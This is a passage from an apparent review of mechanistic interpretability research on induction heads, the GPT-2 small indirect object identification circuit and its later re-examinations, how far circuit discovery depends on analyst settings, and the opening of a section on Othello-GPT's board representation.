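| Singh and colleagues | Attends more to the right label than to the wrong one | Labelling an image after two examples |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Top 2% for attention to the token after an earlier match | Completing a task after ten examples |
| Yang and colleagues | Scored by the same kind of attention, with no cut-off | Continuing an abstract rule |
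| Wang | Top five by the same kind of attention | Lower loss on an exact repeat (Wang calls this in-context copying) |

Most of the apparent contradiction between Olsson's team and Yin and Steinhardt comes from their different measures, shown in the last column. Induction heads can contribute a lot to the drop in loss over a long text but very little to learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also name the choice of measure as the largest source of disagreement. To this extent, the case supports the methods view.

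As the middle column shows, only Olsson and colleagues require a head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their larger models, they found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit. A score based on attention alone would count these as induction heads, although they do the opposite of copying.

Analysts also have to choose a cut-off for what counts as an induction head, because heads vary continuously in how strongly they show induction. Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads typically ranked near the 90th or 95th percentile for induction. If the cut-off had been the top 10 percent instead of the top 2, many of them would have counted as both kinds of head, and it would have been less clear which kind drives few-shot learning.

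Some disagreement remains even with the definitions fixed. Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the drop in loss. Yin and Steinhardt used nearly the same measure, but in models with fewer than 160 million weights they found that ablating induction heads or function-vector heads had no significant effect compared with ablating random heads. The two teams studied different models and ablated them differently. Olsson's team set one head's output to zero and held all attention patterns fixed, while Yin and Steinhardt replaced many heads' outputs with averages and spared the top function-vector heads. Nobody has applied both procedures to the same checkpoint, so it is unclear which of these differences matters.

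Researchers also do not know whether large models need induction heads to learn better mechanisms. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had scored highly for induction earlier, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied.

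Removing heads from a finished model cannot show which of these explanations is right, because a head that is dispensable at the end of training may have been essential earlier. Yin and Steinhardt propose suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. Singh and colleagues have already released software that can hold chosen activations fixed throughout training, but they used it only on their small image-labelling network.

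## The indirect object identification circuit after repeated study

Since 2022, many researchers have studied how the same GPT-2 small checkpoint performs indirect object identification, so differences between their accounts can't come from differences in the network.

In the task from Wang and colleagues, a typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". The names come in two orders, so the right answer is sometimes the first name, as here, and sometimes the second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The team scored the model by its logit for Mary minus its logit for John. The difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3 percent of prompts.

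### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The team traced the circuit backwards from the logits. They replaced a head's output along one route with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference fell. The circuit's main steps are below, in the order the model computes them. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

1. *Duplicate-token heads* (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
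2. *Previous-token heads* (2.2 and 4.11) and *induction heads* (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) provide the same information through the two-head mechanism of the previous section. Here the induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first.
3. *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the final "to" and attend to the second "John". They change the queries of the name-mover heads so that those heads attend less to John, the subject (S).
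4. *Name-mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals. One identifies the repeated name, and the other gives the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated them with prompts that reversed one signal and kept the other, and found that position mattered more.

The other two classes were surprises. Two *negative name movers* (10.7 and 11.10) attend to "Mary" but lower the logit for "Mary". The team discovered eight *backup name movers* by removing all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because these other heads took over. Four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers. The other four vary, and one of them normally copies the subject.

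### The original team's own tests

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. With everything else ablated, it kept 87 percent of the logit difference.

To test whether the circuit was complete, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, performance should drop equally in both. It did when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the worst case, it found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret most of them.

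The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, the team found a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. Some heads therefore contribute very little. A circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit.

The account also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

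### Finding the heads again

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a method called ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes ACDC as repeatedly removing the connections with the smallest measured effect on the output. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates these effects from gradients. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that attribution patching misses some S-inhibition heads when it must produce a very small circuit, because each head seems unimportant by itself. A hybrid method that uses attribution only for a first pass, which leaves many connections in place, keeps all four S-inhibition heads.

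The S-inhibition heads matter a great deal as a group. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads at the final position that would pass a sufficiency test with a threshold of 0.9. No single head in the model scored above 0.073 and no pair scored above 0.466, but three of the four S-inhibition heads passed together. An automated method that ranks heads one by one can easily miss such a group.

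Other methods also identify some of the early heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) independently labels 4.11 a previous-token head and 5.5 and 6.9 induction heads. It agrees less well about layer 0, where it lists 0.5, which isn't in the circuit, as a duplicate-token head. The leading features of 0.1 all concern the word "of". Head 0.1 may still detect duplicates in this task, but that is apparently not its main function.

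Some of this work is not independent of the original. Conmy worked on the 2022 circuit, ACDC and the main study of the negative heads, and nearly everyone started from the published labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can recite the circuit on request, so matching labels from an AI agent are even weaker evidence.

### Why some heads lower the right answer

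Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, because a confident mistake greatly increases the training loss. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 across ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function.

For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the names task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not enough to change the answer.

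The weights support this account. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. The study also found that 77 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained when the team removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The field's defender cited this figure in the 2023 dialogue. The account doesn't specify exactly when the head acts or how strongly. But it explains behavior that seemed counterproductive on one narrow task, and it is consistent with everything Wang's team measured about the head.

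Copy suppression also explains part of *self-repair*, in which later heads make up for ablated ones. If the name movers stop predicting Mary, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the logit for Mary falls less than it otherwise would. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change in what later heads contributed.

The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, so ablating the name movers leads the backup heads to attend to the name and copy it themselves. What they respond to is less clear. Erasing the direction that stands for "Mary" from the name movers' output hardly affected most of the backup heads, so some other information must control them.

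Wang's team suggested that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McDougall's team also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. That form of self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, but the result doesn't settle why the backup heads exist.

### Prompts that should break the algorithm

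Wang and colleagues summarised the mechanism as three steps: find the names, discard any that are repeated, and output the one that remains. If both names are repeated, these steps leave no name to output, but when they tested such prompts, the model chose the wrong name only 23 percent of the time.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the model and the circuit on prompts that name Mary again before the final clause, for instance by adding "Mary was happy". The table gives the logit differences.

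| Prompt | Full model | 26-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the new prompts, which repeat both names, the circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the faithfulness test, which ablates every connection outside the circuit. In the 2022 circuit, only the second "John" feeds the duplicate-token heads, because no other word mattered on the original prompts. The ablation removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit detects only "John" as a repeat and can pick "Mary", the correct answer. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

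The team searched for circuits again on the new prompts. It found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 extra connections for prompts with two Marys or 20 extra for prompts with three. These larger circuits reproduced a little under 80 percent of the model's logit difference. The list of heads therefore generalises well, but the three-step algorithm does not, because it has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. Head 2.2 may help the model choose, because it favours whichever name came first and the model does better on these prompts when that name is Mary.

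### A patch that works for the wrong reason

The position signal is a yes-or-no fact, so it might lie along a single direction in the model's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for that direction with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as desired. If b is the activation on the current prompt, a is the activation on another prompt and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

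b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

The search succeeded in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching between Mary-first and John-first prompts along one direction flipped 74.8 percent of the answers. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it is close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. This is better evidence for a position signal than Wang's team had.

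The search also found a direction in the MLP of layer 8, where Wang's team had seen no significant contribution. In the table, 0 percent means patching left the logit difference unchanged, and more than 100 percent means the wrong name had the higher logit on average after patching.

| What the team patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
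| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole MLP helped the model slightly. Makelov and colleagues explain this with a *dormant pathway*, which involves two directions. The first has different values on the two prompts, but it is disconnected because nothing later in the network uses it. The second could change the output, but it is dormant because it has the same value on both prompts. A patch along the sum of the two takes the difference in the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one, which changes the output through a route that the network wasn't using.

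Their smallest example has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the sum of the first two units' directions. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch leaves the third unit unchanged, but its effect on the output makes it look as if it has found where the network stores its input.

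This can happen in GPT-2 small because each MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, which leaves at least three quarters of its dimensions disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They reported the same pattern in a larger GPT-2 model's recall of facts.

### The reply, and what it left open

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". (This is not the Wu who studied group multiplication.) Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part, and removing that part can weaken the representation.

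To prove this, they applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which performs the computation. With its disconnected part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8, so the test would reject the right answer.

This result depends on the length of the remaining part of the direction. Wu and colleagues used it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov's procedure rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it restores the full effect, giving an output of 5. The illusory direction also passes the test with rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer and both candidates reduce to it. The toy network therefore illustrates how a dormant pathway works but can't establish whether the test detects one.

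The second objection is that the effect is too small. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve when the model's preference falls only from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. But GPT-2 small starts with odds of more than 30 to 1 on this task, and cutting the logit difference by 46.7 percent reduces them to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even if the answer rarely changes. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share the signal, so no single one should be expected to flip the answer.

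Wu's team also criticised the experiment on facts because Makelov's team had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may work only for that pair.

The two teams agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues reproduced the search and flipped about 70 percent of answers from the residual stream and 4 percent from the MLP. They also found that the position signal is spread over many heads. Among the heads of layer 8, leaving out 8.6 or 8.10 did the most damage, as expected from the 2022 account. But a direction confined to those two heads flipped fewer than 20 percent of answers.

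The two teams still disagree about how to interpret such cases. Wu's team would regard a well-supported one as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov's team accepts that an MLP could contain two real representations that normally cancel, but finds it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair. The result with random weights supports Makelov's team, since training can't have put a representation in random weights.

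Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a way to measure the problem in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other parts have an opposing effect. By this measure, both of Makelov's learned directions overstate what the network does, the MLP direction by about 55 percentage points and the residual-stream direction by 17. Tanyel and Ayvaz say the comparison doesn't settle whether the excess is an illusion.

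### One head, two signals

Finding a direction that reliably carries the position signal doesn't explain how the model computes that signal. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method starts from each head's attention and finds the components that caused it and the directions they write to.

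In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of names. Name mover 9.9 has the same role in both but receives very different signals. In one prompt where the right name, Kelly, comes after Jack, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes the matching feature at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to Kelly because the two match. When the right name comes first, that label doesn't help, and the model relies on broader cues about repetition and sentence structure. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to find subtle differences between the two orders, but otherwise agreed closely with the 2022 circuit.

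This changes the description of S-inhibition. Wang's team described a signal to avoid John, while Franco's team describes one that helps the name mover find Kelly. With only two names, both descriptions predict the same behaviour, because attention that leaves one name mostly goes to the other. Their predictions might differ on a prompt with three names. The descriptions of the signals are also tentative, since a language model wrote them and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the interpretability test that Franco's team used.

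### The same task in Pythia

Pythia-160M also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but it is a different network trained on different data. Tigges and colleagues studied the task in the Pythia models in 2024 and, according to Makou and colleagues, found consistent circuits across model sizes. That supports universality within one family of models.

Franco and colleagues applied their method to both networks. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped more by the wording of the prompt, such as whether it started with "While" or "Then", than by the order of the names. The two models may follow the same broad procedure, but an analyst who studied only one of them would be misled about which changes to a prompt matter.

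### How the 2022 claims have fared

| Claim about GPT-2 small | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers copy the name they attend to | Confirmed | Nainani and colleagues found the same heads on altered prompts |
| S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | Confirmed | Three of the four pass a sufficiency test together |
| The S-inhibition heads send a position signal | Refined | It lies largely along one direction, and its source varies with the order of names |
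| Negative name movers hedge the model's bets | Refined | For head 10.7, this is one case of general copy suppression |
| Backup heads replace ablated name movers | Refined | Negative heads do 39% of the repair, and what controls the backups is partly unknown |
| The model discards every repeated name | Contradicted | It usually answers correctly when both names are repeated |
| The circuit behaves like the full model | Contradicted beyond the original prompts | It outperforms the model when Mary is repeated |
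| The circuit is complete | Contradicted by the original team | Removing some sets of heads leaves a gap of up to 3.09 |
| Induction heads supply a pointer to the first "John" | Untested in detail | Later work confirms that two are induction heads, but not how they produce the pointer |
| Attention heads do the essential work | Untested | None of these studies explains why the task fails without the later MLPs |

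## How far a discovered circuit depends on the analyst's settings

The original team found the indirect object circuit by hand, choosing each experiment in the light of the last. Automated search replaces most of that judgement with settings that the analyst fixes in advance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A search program scores the connections and keeps the ones that seem to matter. Two analysts who run the same program on the same checkpoint can still get different circuits, because they have at least seven choices to make:

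- *Search objective*: what the program measures when it scores a connection, and how it estimates it.
- *Ablation type*: whether it replaces a connection's signal with zero, an average, or the signal from another prompt.
- *Corrupted inputs*: which other prompts supply the replacement signals, for instance the same sentence with three unrelated names.
- *Metric*: how the analyst judges the finished circuit, for instance by the logit difference between the two names or by the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
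- *Size threshold*: how well a circuit must score before the search stops adding connections.
- *Prompts*: the wording of the test sentences.
- *Seed*: the random number that determines which prompts the program samples.

Two reasonable choices of what to replace a component's output with can reverse the ranking of components by importance. Suppose component P raises the logit of every name by 5 on every prompt. Component Q raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 when "Mary" is the right answer and lowers it by 2 when it isn't. An analyst who sets each component's output to zero in turn on a Mary prompt sees the logit for "Mary" fall by 5 without P and by 2 without Q, so P looks more important. An analyst who instead substitutes each component's output from a John prompt sees no change for P and a fall of 4 for Q, so Q looks more important. Both measurements are correct, but the first analyst is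 asking what makes the model say "Mary" at all, and the second what makes it say "Mary" rather than "John".

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

In a 2024 study of faithfulness scores, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the 26-head circuit, which had kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference in the original test. Other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100 percent, where the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, or below 0, where it scored the wrong name higher. Keeping only the connections and word positions in the original account, which is arguably the test that fits that account best, gave a score well above 100 percent.

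The circuit's score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. The original team averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average and still differ from it on many prompts.

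Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiled program instead of training, so that the mechanism is known. One of these computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test, but not when its signal is replaced with the identical one from another input. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when grading three search methods that all relied on replacement, and none of the methods fully recovered it. All three scored perfectly when graded against the circuit that replacement implies. The mismatch of settings therefore accounted for the whole failure, as the methods view would predict.

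### Running the same search again

Some of the variation would remain if everyone used the same settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that can vary with the sample. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of each connection on each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used attribution patching, which estimates these effects faster from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

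To see how this affects whole circuits, they resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 10 connections each that share 5 overlap by 5/15, or 33 percent. Overlap averaged 56 percent across eight combinations of model and task. It was 67 percent for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, but 34 percent for the same task in a version of Llama with a billion weights. Overlap was higher, at about 80 percent, when they generated fresh prompts or reworded the old ones, so the resampling figure may exaggerate how much two teams with their own prompts would differ.

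Changing the settings could reduce the overlap between circuits further. On a task where the Llama model had to complete a date range with a later year, changing how the search averaged effects and what it substituted for ablated signals cut the overlap to 9 percent. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, and the figures imply that they shared only 3. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of prompts, so neither was clearly better.

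Some of the other low overlaps are less informative. For indirect object identification in the same model, seven combinations of settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 connections, whose predictions differed from the full model's on 69 to 82 percent of prompts. If none of the circuits reproduces the behaviour, the differences between them reveal little about how the model produces it.

The searches also had more in common than the overlaps suggest. In 330 runs on the date task in GPT-2 small, with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and only a few appeared in more than 80 percent of the runs. The settings mostly determined which connections the search picked from this small pool.

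Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that analysts call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 80 percent. Only one of their eight combinations meets this threshold. They note that instability does not prove that several explanations fit the network equally well, since more data or better estimates might remove the instability.

Another response is to report the variation as part of the result. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search under many configurations and sorts connections into a core, a contingent group and noise, according to how often they appear. This makes the choice of settings visible but doesn't eliminate it, because the frequencies depend on which configurations the analyst includes.

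### A grid of 15,840 analyses

In other sciences, running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting the spread of results is called *multiverse analysis*. Short and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that a single analysis hides the other tests its author could have run. If a finding depends on which version the analyst picks, other studies are less likely to reproduce it.

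Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this to circuit discovery with a legal use in mind. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. A provider might file a circuit as part of that documentation, and Mahale asks whether a second competent analyst would have filed something compatible.

Mahale took every option in the grid from published work and registered the plan before running it. The grid combined seven search objectives, seven ablation types with up to four kinds of corrupted input, four metrics, three thresholds, two sets of prompt wording and five seeds. That makes 18,480 combinations, or *specifications*, all for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. An error in the software library crashed every run with one of the search objectives, leaving 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of those, or 52.3 percent,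 no circuit met the threshold. The results come from the remaining 7,561.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour lies and how widely it is spread, such as "late layers, sparse". There were nine different statements. The most common, at 41.1 percent, described a widely distributed circuit in early layers, and the next, at 28.5 percent, described a sparse one in late layers.

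Mahale's main measure is the *flip rate*, the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements. Suppose ten analysts split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements. They form 45 pairs. The group of five contains 10 agreeing pairs, the group of three contains 3 and the group of two contains 1. The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69. In general, if n analysts out of N give each statement, the flip rate is

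F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Mahale's grid had a flip rate of 73.2 percent, slightly worse than the ten analysts. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent.

### How much of this is circuit size?

The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A third of them had 10, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1 percent, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Based on Mahale's count of circuits at each size, 47 percent of pairs have one circuit at least 25 times as large as the other, which limits their overlap to 4 percent. The median overlap of 4 percent therefore results largely from the difference in sizes.

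Circuit size also affects the statements, partly because they mention it. Mahale acknowledges this and reports the flip rate with size held fixed, and also the rate for random sets of connections.

| Pairs compared | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Pairs judged by the same metric | 59.4% | |
| Pairs of the same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
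| Pairs of the same size, if the statement names only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Fixing the circuit size reduces disagreement far more than fixing any one of the seven settings. Of those settings, the metric makes the biggest difference, and fixing any of the others leaves the disagreement rate above 70 percent. With size fixed, discovered circuits also disagree less than random ones, so their agreement isn't due to chance alone.

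The 27.5 percent figure averages very different cases. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections yielded the same statement, while for smaller circuits the flip rate at a given size was between 34 and 58 percent. The agreement among the largest circuits means little, because random circuits of those sizes also always yielded a single statement. Circuits that large touch every component in the model, so the program cannot distinguish them.

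Discarding specifications also distorts the results. The threshold rejected 78 percent of specifications judged by sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, but only 0.3 percent of those judged by comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does. As a result, comprehensiveness, one of four metrics, accounts for more than half of the surviving circuits. It can favour a few connections that the model needs but that can't do the task by themselves. This probably helps explain why the smallest circuits were right only about 51 percent of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names.

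Mahale lists most of these limits and adds that the study covers one model and one task. It also has only one author. The study shows that analysts who use this library and can choose any circuit size will often contradict each other. It is weaker evidence that they would still disagree after rejecting circuits that can't do the task.

### The filability rule

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a statement is stable enough to file with a regulator. The filer lists the defensible settings with a citation for each, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and runs the whole grid of settings. The most common statement is *filable* if its share of the results is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of dissent. Even a tolerance of 20 percent requires a share of 80 percent, and the ten analysts in the example above would fail because their most common statement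 has only 50 percent. In Mahale's grid, the most common statement had 41.1 percent. The vaguest version of the statement, which allowed only two possible answers, reached 72.9 percent and also failed.

The rule would spare a regulator from having to decide which settings are right. But the filer chooses which settings count as defensible, and a narrower list makes it easier to pass. A statement can also pass without being informative. A filer who allowed only circuits of 5,000 or more connections would get complete agreement, but so would someone who picked the connections at random. Mahale asks filers to report results separately for each circuit size, which would help a careful reader notice this problem. A more direct fix would be to require a statement to be more stable than one from random circuits of the same size.

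### Different circuits that do the same job

Counting differences between circuits may mislead, because the circuits may be interchangeable. Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a sequence. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and "A B C", the model should produce "D". The team kept the search settings fixed for each model and varied only how common the words in the prompts were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control for each model, with three sets of prompts for each condition, and extracted 75 circuits in total.

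The circuits overlapped by an average of about 79 percent in the smallest model but only 37 to 38 percent in the largest. Even within a single frequency band, only 21 to 27 percent of the largest model's connections appeared in all three circuits.

These differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. The team started with the strictest core, the connections found in all five conditions, then added those unique to one band and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the band the added connections came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the accuracy that the strictest core lacked. The strictest core contained a disproportionate share of the heads that attend to the previous token and most of the heads that behave like induction heads.

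The team also checked that its tests could detect a real difference. It trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

When the team kept every outgoing connection from each component in the strictest core, instead of only those the search had selected, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A list of heads can therefore look nearly complete even when the list of connections leaves out much of what the task requires, which helps explain why accounts can agree about heads but not about connections.

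### Why one study finds equivalence and the other a kappa of 0.015

Mahale anticipated this objection and measured whether the circuits in the grid got the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60 percent of prompts on average. *Cohen's kappa* corrects such a figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's value was 0.015, and the paper concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

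Part of the contrast between the papers disappears when they are compared by kappa, which Makou and colleagues also calculated. In the four larger models, their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands.

Kappa can be zero whether two circuits do the task well or merely guess. If two circuits are each right on 92 percent of prompts and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 85 percent of prompts by chance (0.92² + 0.08²), and kappa is zero. If two circuits guess and are each right 51 percent of the time, they agree on about half the prompts, and kappa is again zero. Kappa measures whether two circuits fail on the same prompts, not whether they succeed in the same way, so Mahale's figure does not refute the objection.

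The remaining contrast comes from the designs.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Main task | Indirect object identification | Copying a sequence |
| What varied | Seven analyst settings | Word frequency and the sample of prompts |
| Search method | Mostly estimates from gradients | ACDC, which tests connections by patching them |
| Circuit size | 10 to 10,000 connections | Similar within each model |
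| Accuracy of the circuits | About 51% to 95%, depending on size | 88% to 96% on average in the four larger models |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 60% | 78% to 93% in the four larger models |

The Pythia circuits all came from one careful procedure, and the team chose its thresholds so that the circuits would work. Mahale's circuits only had to meet a threshold on one of four metrics, and many barely did the task. The search method probably matters too. When Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based search, circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of the four larger models. They needed up to five times as many connections to recover half of it.

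Neither study refutes the other. Makou and colleagues show that working circuits can differ in most of their connections and still do the same job, so low overlap alone is poor evidence of different mechanisms. But they varied the inputs much more than the analyst's settings. They tried neighbouring thresholds, which changed circuit size two- or threefold but changed transfer between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. That is reassuring, but those thresholds cover only a small part of Mahale's grid.

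Repeating a search with identical settings still gave different connections, so shared rules would not make analysts' circuits match. Shared rules might still make the circuits equally good, which matters more for most purposes.

Mahale has registered a smaller grid for Pythia-160M, one of the five models in the other study, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. Running it will remove one difference between the two studies' designs. It would be more informative to reject circuits that can't do the task, compare the rest at equal size, and test whether one circuit's connections can replace another's.

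## Whether Othello-GPT has a model of the board

Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves. Analysts agree that its activations contain the state of the board, but they have disagreed about how that state is represented. They also disagree about whether the network computes it by one general procedure or by many local rules. Most of them studied the same released checkpoint.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Later moves can flip them back, so a disc's colour depends on the whole game, not just on who placed it.

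Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on Othello games. It had eight layers, each with eight heads, and one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games. Neither received the rules or a picture of the board. The top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the random-games version, 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another version only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its top choice was illegal 0.02 percent of the time.

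### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each option with a weighted sum of the activations. Their non-linear probe was a small MLP. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
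| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7 percent is about one wrong square per board. The team concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might compute the board itself when the network has not. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly addresses this doubt, but editing the activations addresses it better.

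For each test, the team chose one square and adjusted the network's activations at the latest move until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated this at each later layer, then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counted as an error. In 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can produce, and that were therefore absent from its training, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

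### Mine and yours

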